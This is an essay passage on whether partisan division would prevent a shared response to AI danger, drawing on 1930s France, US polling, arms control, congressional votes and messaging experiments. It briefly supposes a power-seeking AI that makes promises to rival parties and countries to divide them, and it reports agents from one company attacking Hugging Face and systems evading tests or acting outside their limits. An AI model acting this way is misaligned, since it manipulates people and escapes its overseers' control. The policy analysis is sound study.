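Historians have raised several objections to the view that division ruined France. Robert Frank has shown that Blum's government, the one conservatives hated most, began a rearmament program of 14 billion francs in September 1936, more than the army had asked for. The deaths of about 1.4 million French soldiers in the First World War also made both left and right reluctant to fight. Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* that the Allies had strong enough forces to win in 1940 but lost because French commanders misjudged where the main German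 attack would come. On May's account, better intelligence would have helped France more than national unity.

Delay can also be a deliberate choice. *When states appease*, an article on Britain in the 1930s, mentions the argument that leaders sometimes appease a dangerous enemy to gain time to build up their forces. Ivan Savic likewise examines British and French decisions in terms of uncertainty about the rising state and the value of waiting. Waiting makes sense if one's own side is gaining strength faster than the threat. For AI, that would require research on controlling AI systems to advance faster than the systems themselves.

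The French did come together eventually. In a poll in the summer of 1939, 76% said that France should use force if Germany tried to seize the city of Danzig, and in September parliament voted money for the war without opposition. But by then Germany had absorbed Austria and broken up Czechoslovakia, whose army of more than 30 divisions might have fought beside the French. If political division harmed France, it probably did so by delaying its response until Germany was stronger. This supports the more careful form of the premise, about acting in time. A country that recognized AI danger three years late could be in a worse position than France was, because there might be no allies left to reverse the defeat.

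### Whether an outside threat brings people together

An older idea is that a common enemy unites a divided society. The sociologist William Graham Sumner argued in 1906 that war with outsiders makes peace inside a group. In 2019 the columnist David Brooks predicted that Americans would come together once they realized that China was a dangerous foe. If this idea is right, the danger from AI might end the divisions that people fear will prevent a common response to it.

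Rachel Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, tested the idea on the United States in three ways. She began with speeches in Congress about 30 countries that had set off a total of 71 security crises for the United States between 1873 and 2015. She measured how accurately a computer program could identify each speaker's party from the words of the speech. Accuracy of 50 percent, no better than chance, meant the parties were talking about the country in the same way, and 100 percent meant they were as far apart as the method could measure. During a crisis, accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point, and even this effect became uncertain once Myrick allowed for changes that affected speeches about every country at the same time. The unifying effect came mostly from a few crises before 1940. More recent crises have coincided with slightly more partisan speeches.

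For the second test, Myrick used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to see whether crises narrowed the gap between the parties' views of the president. She scored approval as 1, neutrality as 0 and disapproval as −1, so the gap could be as large as 2. It narrowed by about 0.06 to 0.08 during a crisis. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and the rest was not statistically significant. In election years, by comparison, the gap was about 0.12 wider. The attacks of September 11, 2001, brought the parties together, but within two years both the gap in approval and the partisanship of speeches about foreign adversaries had reached the highest levels Myrick had recorded up to then.

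The third test was an experiment in June 2019 with 2,500 American adults. A control group read nothing, while the others read a report, based on a real intelligence assessment, about China's spying, weapons and ability to attack power grids. The report named either "nonpartisan experts" or the Trump administration as its source. The gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether China was a threat was about two-thirds smaller among people who read the nonpartisan version than in the control group. It was twice as large as in the control group among those who read the Trump version, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not. Neither version significantly reduced dislike between the parties.

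The nonpartisan report did not bring the parties closer on whether military force against China would be acceptable, so agreeing on a danger again did not lead them to agree on a remedy. The effect of Trump's name may also depend on the circumstances. In a later experiment with similar warnings about China from the Biden and Trump administrations, Democrats and Republicans moved in much the same direction whoever gave the warning. But that experiment did not find that the threat united people either.

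### An enemy that is not a country

Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. AI is the closest thing to such a threat that anyone has seriously proposed. Myrick studied threats from foreign states, and a nonhuman threat could differ from them in ways that make a common response easier or harder.

Countries might find it easier to respond together to AI because they could all be on the same side. PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility* summarizes research on divided societies in which outside threats strengthened national feeling mainly by making people more hostile to foreigners. Unity of that kind would make a treaty harder to reach. If people directed their hostility at a machine instead, Americans could feel united without disliking the Chinese.

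Before a disaster, however, people would mostly see the company that built the machine, or the foreign government they expected to build the next one. The coronavirus was not human either, but some Americans blamed China for it, and the parties divided over the disease within weeks. Myrick mentions a distinction between threats that frighten people without any political message, such as infectious disease, and threats that somebody has to explain to them. Loss of control over AI needs a lot of explaining, so it should divide people even more easily than a virus.

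Myrick also points out that a threat can favor one party. Russian interference in the 2016 election appeared to help Trump, and Democrats came to see Russia as a much greater danger than Republicans did. An AI system could divide the parties in the same way if it or its owner seemed to favor one of them.

Unlike a virus, an AI system could make promises to opposing sides, so division could strengthen the system as well as weaken the response to it. A system seeking power might offer one party help in winning elections and the other protection from its rivals, or offer each of two countries an advantage over the other. Hitler similarly presented himself to French conservatives as a barrier against communism, and some of them saw this as a reason not to resist him.

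### Whose division matters

Premise 5 does not specify who is divided. Voters rarely decide on a response themselves. If they disagree about AI danger, politicians may lose votes by acting, but in the United States a divided electorate cannot block a bill directly, as legislators can. Officials decide how strictly to apply a law and can delay or weaken it if they disagree with its purpose. A head of government can sometimes settle an argument among officials, as Reagan did over the ozone treaty, or act without waiting for legislators or voters.

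In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He discussed it in secret for six days with a small group of advisers and told the leaders of Congress about his decision only two hours before he announced it on television. Perhaps a dozen people in one room had to settle their differences that week. A similarly small group might decide how to respond to an AI emergency if it happened in a data center that the government could order a company to shut down, but a law or a treaty would involve many more people.

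American-Soviet arms control shows that two governments can disagree about a great deal and still restrain a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite views on property, religion and elections, and they supported opposite sides in wars around the world. Yet in the summer of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved that treaty by 80 votes to 19. In 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Four years later he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases. The Senate approved it by 93 to 5.

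Each government could sign these treaties without changing its mind about the other, as long as it preferred a world with fewer of the other's bombs. This is strong evidence that hostile ideologies do not make agreement impossible, and suggests that an agreement on AI would not have to wait for the American and Chinese publics to trust each other.

But AI danger lacks some of what made arms control work. Soviet generals knew that an American warhead could kill them. To limit AI for the same reason, each government would have to fear its own systems as well as the other's. Arms control was also slow. The first treaty to limit nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima, even though the public had seen photographs of what the weapon did.

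The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1972 both signed a ban on biological weapons without routine inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it by running an enormous secret program. A treaty on AI might therefore work better for large data centers, which are hard to hide, than for research that a few people could do in an ordinary office.

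### Promises that last until the next election

A divided country may sign an agreement and later abandon it. Duke Today (2020) quotes Myrick on the nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration helped negotiate and the Trump administration later left. Myrick argues that American promises are less believable when a leader has partisan reasons to undo a predecessor's policies. Her dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics*, draws on survey experiments and interviews in Washington and concludes that growing polarization makes the United States a less reliable ally and a less credible adversary. In Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), she discusses how swings between administrations destabilize foreign policy.

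Party division in the United States could prevent a slowdown agreement that both the current president and the Chinese government want. In the example of two governments deciding whether to slow down or race, slowing down was the better choice only if the other government was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose China is sure the current president would keep an agreement, but sees a 50% chance that the other party will win the next election. If that party would withdraw with a probability of 60%, the agreement has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% chance of surviving, and China should slow down. If the probability of withdrawal is 80%, the chance of survival falls to 60%, and China should race.

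### Counting the votes

A divided public might still produce enough legislative votes to pass an ordinary law. Suppose a bill needs 60 of 100 votes, each party holds 50 seats, and legislators support the bill in the same proportions as their party's voters. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If the same shares supported the bill, it would get 38 Democratic and 27 Republican votes and pass with 65.

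| Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 54% | 22 points | 38 + 27 = 65 | Passes |
| 90% | 20% | 70 points | 45 + 10 = 55 | Fails |
| 96% | 24% | 72 points | 48 + 12 = 60 | Passes |

The bill in the last row passes even though the parties are further apart on it than on the bill that fails. If the parties have equal numbers of seats and legislators mirror their voters, only the average support matters, so a nearly unanimous party can make up for much of the other's reluctance.

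Legislators don't always vote the way their voters want, though. If a Republican president opposed the first bill and two thirds of its 27 Republican supporters gave in, the bill would fail with 38 + 9 = 47 votes, even though most voters in both parties still agreed with it. A split among voters would make it easier for those Republicans to give in, but the president's opposition would be the cause of the defeat.

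The number of seats also matters. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). If 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans then supported a bill, as in the second row, it would get about 59 votes, one short of passing. If all 56 Democrats supported it, they would need only four of the 44 Republicans to reach 60. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, to reach 67 votes, as well as two thirds of the House.

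### Ninety-nine votes to one

The parties have already acted together on AI at least once. In the summer of 2025, Trump's tax and spending bill included a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. As Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues recount in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, states that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Officials from both parties objected, including 17 Republican governors. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

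The vote fits public opinion at the time. In a poll by Eichen and colleagues that April, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, and 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought that AI would threaten the future of humanity. After the researchers controlled for age, race, education, ideology and other traits, views on regulation did not differ significantly by party.

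But the senators agreed less than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and he was going to lose. Those who had opposed the ban all along had different reasons, such as protecting children online, musicians' voices or the rights of states, and few of them needed to believe in AI danger. The vote also kept a power that states already had, so senators could join it without agreeing on a single rule for AI companies. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the vote did not settle the matter.

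### Agreement that has not become law

Wide agreement among voters, such as the 86% support for independent safety standards, has not yet led to the kind of federal law they say they want. In September 2026, dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow were before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A draft Senate bill would have given companies a legal duty to take care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

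That draft came close to what many voters want, and members of both parties were negotiating over it. But *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators could not agree on how far to go. Days later, the window to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By the end of the month, Cruz and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, said their talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

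Some of the disagreement was within one party. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have suspended state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A week later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as divided between compromising with Republicans and writing sweeping rules of their own. People who share a fear of AI can still defeat a bill if some of them think it is too weak and others think it is too strong.

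Congress also had earlier chances to act. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, recognized the importance of AI and sought support from both parties. They blame him for holding much of the work behind closed doors. The secrecy may have weakened public pressure, but secrecy can also make compromise easier, and they don't show that open hearings would have produced a law.

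Money is another possible explanation. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argues that politicians in both parties are afraid to oppose the AI industry, although their voters want them to. He cites a question from the September Politico poll that asked people to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said they would stop. Wilkins treats this as a wish to end the build-up of AI, but the question assumed that the warning signs had already appeared. It is still plausible that politicians fear the industry's money. That fear, like the low priority most voters give to AI, would affect politicians even if the parties agreed completely.

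The missing law shows that ending the division among voters would not be enough to produce one. It does not prove that party division is harmless, because the president's opposition to a slowdown may have discouraged Republican senators from compromising. In that case, division among leaders would have prevented a law despite agreement among voters.

The next Congress will be a better test. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control in January, think the rapid growth of AI requires action. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) describes a proposal by Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and set up a bipartisan joint committee. Party division will have blocked the response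 if Democrats unite behind such a bill and it fails because it lacks four Republican votes, or Trump vetoes it, but not if Democrats can't agree among themselves on how strong to make it.

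## Whether the division can be prevented

People who want restraints on AI disagree about how to handle party division. Some want to keep AI danger out of party politics. Others would welcome a party making it a cause, because they think laws pass when one party makes opposing them politically damaging for the other. A more pessimistic group expects the parties to divide whatever anyone does, and wants to prepare for that.

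### Keeping AI danger out of party politics

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post on LessWrong, imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. The author concludes that campaigners on AI danger should take political positions only where the danger requires it, as with treaties or rules on computing power, and keep quiet about issues such as immigration or the Middle East. The author also recommends recruiting champions in both parties. Climate campaigners lost the support of one party even though they appealed to everyone's children, so the author thinks agreement between parties lasts only while somebody works to maintain it.

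Some advocates would also avoid associating with campaigns against biased software, which many conservatives see as left-wing, and put most of their effort into whichever party is losing interest. In late 2026 that would be the Republicans. But this outreach can backfire, because an attack on arrogant elites that wins over conservatives may sound to liberals like conservative rhetoric.

Several commenters disagreed with the post. One argued that avoiding the left had already done harm, because people worried about AI took jobs at AI companies and helped them race, when the left could have taught them to distrust commercial motives. The author replied that Republicans were in power and that much of the left considers AI a scam, which is hard to reconcile with fearing that it could end the world. Another commenter expected AI safety to split between nationalists and internationalists. Staying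 silent about zoning would do little to prevent that split, since a treaty is one of the main remedies for AI danger.

There is some evidence that the subject a bill is attached to affects whether the parties divide over it. In the state legislatures that Jacobson and colleagues studied, advocates of AI bills kept the support of both parties partly by attaching each bill to a policy area where the parties weren't already fighting, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". An advocate might, for instance, present a rule on emergency shutdowns as disaster planning instead of consumer protection. But this gets harder as AI becomes a political subject of its own, and Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunities narrowed after 2022, as lobbyists became better organized and legislators proposed stronger rules.

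The choice of messenger matters too. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, gave people corrections of false claims about the scientific consensus and varied the speaker's party. Republicans speaking against their party's interest were the most persuasive. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, call people whose support for a view is unexpected "surprising validators" and note that they become rarer as opinions sort into two camps. Advocates who want Republican messengers on AI danger should therefore find them early, before speaking up would make them lose their standing in the party.

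### Letting a party take it up

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that when few voters care about a subject, politicians and lobbyists largely decide it among themselves. The paper does not propose making AI one party's issue, but a party could bring AI danger the attention it lacks, because it has candidates in every state and a reason to keep mentioning anything that embarrasses its rival.

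Climate policy offers some support for this strategy. The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed with no Republican votes, and three years later Republicans ended many of its tax credits early with no Democratic votes. A party that acts alone can pass a law sooner than one that waits for agreement, but a restraint on AI might have to last much longer than three years.

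The climate law would also be hard to copy. Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited mostly to taxes and spending, which would exclude most AI safety rules. Trump can also veto Democratic bills until January 2029, so anyone who expects AI to become dangerous before then can't rely on a federal law that only Democrats support. States can act sooner. In 2025 California, which Democrats control, passed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though Trump's order against state AI laws may lead to a court challenge.

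A party could also make its rival lose votes over AI without dividing the public. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had publicly opposed federal limits on state AI laws. Each respondent considered a candidate from a randomly chosen party who took a randomly chosen position on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support by backing laws that make AI companies liable for harms to children, especially among their own party's voters. If this finding is right, each party has a reason to go further than the other in backing such laws, and neither can easily become the only party identified with the issue.

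People are poor judges of what would change their vote, and almost everyone wants to protect children. But the respondents were nearly as strict about an accident closer to AI danger. 69% wanted major penalties for a company whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, compared with 70% for a company whose chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide.

### Preparing for a split

Voters can agree that AI is risky even if their views on regulating it divide by party. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Those who expect politicization can still point to signs that it has begun. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which voters' party predicted their views on regulating AI.

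Political argument about AI does not always divide people, either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how each statement changed readers' answers, in percentage points.

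| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The effects did not differ significantly between left and right. The statements mostly made optimists more worried and pessimists less worried. None of them made people more willing to sign a petition, which is evidence against the hope that a party campaign would mobilize people. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no lasting effect on policy views. Because the invented politician had no party, the experiment can't show what happens when voters hear Trump say one thing about AI and a leading Democrat say the opposite.

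One way to prepare is to warn people that somebody will try to politicize the science. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen 2018) presents experiments that Bolsen and Druckman published in 2015. They surveyed 2,484 Americans about either carbon nanotubes or fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas from rock. Participants read nothing, a favorable scientific finding, or the finding together with a claim that politics had made such science hard to trust. Some also read a warning to dismiss that claim before they saw it, or a correction afterward. A final group got the correction and a prompt to aim for accuracy. Each group had 185 to 213 people, according to Pate and colleagues. The table gives average support for the technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

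| What participants read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific finding | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Finding with politicizing claim | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Warning, then finding with claim | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Finding with claim, then correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same, with accuracy prompt | 4.71 | 4.60 |

The politicizing claim lowered support for fracking from 5.93 to 2.02. With a warning, support was 5.56, so the warning prevented about 91% of the loss. For nanotubes, it prevented about 82%. A correction alone undid less than half of the loss, and a correction with the accuracy prompt undid between 60% and 70%.

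These effects are suspiciously large. A drop of 3.91 points is 65% of the scale, whereas the balanced information in the Yale nanotechnology study moved each cultural group by about 5% of its scale. The ranking of the defenses is probably more reliable than the size of their effects.

The same defenses failed on climate change. In July 2014, Bolsen and Druckman tested 924 Democrats and Republicans, grouped by party and by how much they knew about politics and energy. A statement of the scientific consensus made people more likely to believe that humans cause climate change, except among well-informed Republicans, whose beliefs didn't change with any version of the text. A politicizing claim eliminated this gain among less informed people in both parties, and neither a warning nor a correction restored it. Fewer than 60 people on average read each version, so the experiment could have missed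 a modest benefit from either one. But *Science-Relevant Misinformation* (2023), which combines many experiments, also finds that corrections work better on issues that aren't politically polarized.

This kind of preparation therefore has to begin before the parties divide. It also needs a claim to defend, which in the nanotube and fracking experiments was an accepted scientific finding. Scientists do not agree about AI danger as a whole, so an honest warning could protect only narrower findings, such as that a particular system had evaded its tests.

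### Tests of messages about AI danger

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

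The message about existential risk did poorly with nearly every group, which suggests that partisanship doesn't explain its weakness. But forcing people to choose between messages only shows how the messages rank, and a message that ranks last might still persuade many people if they heard it alone.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should build support for regulation by talking about jobs and children. This conflicts with the advice to avoid a second cause, although both sides want the same restraints. Someone who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may be satisfied once companies add parental controls. A coalition built that way could pass useful laws without producing shared recognition of AI danger. It might also break up when asked to support limits on systems that no child would use.

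Arguments against regulation do not seem to split the parties easily. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people found the argument that regulation harms innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities of both parties favored five proposals to regulate AI. Real campaigns would be a harder test, because opponents can repeat their argument for months and attach a politician's name to it.

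Focus groups suggest how to make remedies more acceptable to conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their support is encouraging for a treaty, though a few focus groups can't show how common this view is.

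### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute on October 22, 2025, is the broadest attempt so far to keep AI danger out of party politics. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

Supporters of the call to ban superintelligence included Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also names Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Future of Life Institute, seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement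 gathered more than 29,000 signatures within days and eventually about 134,000. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization, reported on it without treating it as a left-wing project.

The organizers seem to have avoided a problem with their earlier letter. In March 2023 they asked AI companies to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and researchers who studied bias and other existing harms objected that the letter drew attention away from those harms. The 2025 statement listed many reasons for concern. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes it as listing concerns that range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. Supporters could sign because of any of these, so the statement shows that people from both sides will back a very strong remedy, but not that they all recognize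 the same danger.

The condition about public support would also change the effect of a divided public. Under current law, division makes it easier for companies to continue, because restraining them requires new legislation. If the prohibition were already in force, division would keep it in place, since support from half the country for lifting it would not amount to strong buy-in. But advocates would first need enough agreement to pass the prohibition.

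They did not get that in the following year. Trump signed his order against state AI laws less than two months after the statement appeared, and Congress passed no prohibition. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. The gap might have been wider without the statement, but there is no comparison group to test this. The best-known political signers were commentators and former officials who could not deliver votes in Congress, and Republican voters were still hearing a different message from the president. The coalition did keep one of its most useful messengers, Bannon, who was still warning about AI when he and Sanders appeared at the same event eleven months after the statement.

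### Whether an AI disaster would unite people

Engagious was testing messages in the summer of 2026, when details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public. Warnings from company heads had failed to convince conservatives, and in August its researchers tested the story of the attack instead. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. People who might have dismissed talk of catastrophe as fearmongering began to find a catastrophe plausible.

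The August script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the story may not explain the whole effect. But it makes sense that the story would persuade someone like Carl, who took company heads' warnings for boasting, because an attack is harder to dismiss that way when another company was the victim.

Even convincing evidence might not bring people together at first. After three warnings, Ruth put the danger at about 88% and Carl at about 1%. Suppose an incident then occurs that both think is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Ruth's odds rise from 64:9 to 640:9, or about 99%, and Carl's rise from 1:72 to 10:72, or about 12%. They are still about 86 points apart. After a second independent incident, Carl is at 58% and Ruth is nearly certain, so the gap falls to about 42 points. A pollster who measured only the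 gap would wrongly conclude that the first incident had changed nothing.

National polls through September 2026 show no clear effect from reports of AI agents acting outside their limits. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in February and September, although different pollsters asked the questions. A brief dip in Republicans' opinion of AI in early September is consistent with a scare after the Hugging Face attack, but may be unrelated. To measure an incident's effect, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question before and after it, and check whether they had heard of it.

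We can only guess what a much larger disaster would do, and history offers examples on both sides. In 1962, a bill to tighten American drug rules was struggling in the Senate when news spread that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Within months, both houses of Congress unanimously passed a stronger version of the bill. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a Senate measure to expand the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed the following April.

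Both events horrified people, and both times there was a specific proposal to vote on. But by 2012 guns had divided the parties for decades, and an organized lobby could punish Republicans who compromised. Drug safety had no such history in 1962. An AI disaster in 2026 would probably fall somewhere between the two, since the parties' leaders disagree about AI but most voters have not made it part of their identity. If the parties keep moving apart on AI, the same disaster a few years later might do less to unite them.

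Whom people blamed would also matter. If a Chinese model caused the damage, Americans might unite against China and demand faster American development. If the system belonged to a company close to the president, his supporters would have a reason to call the disaster an ordinary accident, and his opponents to call it a scandal. If a criminal used AI to attack a power grid, people might agree to restrict access to powerful systems but not to stop building them. Shared recognition is most likely if a system plainly acted against its own developers and harmed people in several countries, but could still be switched off.
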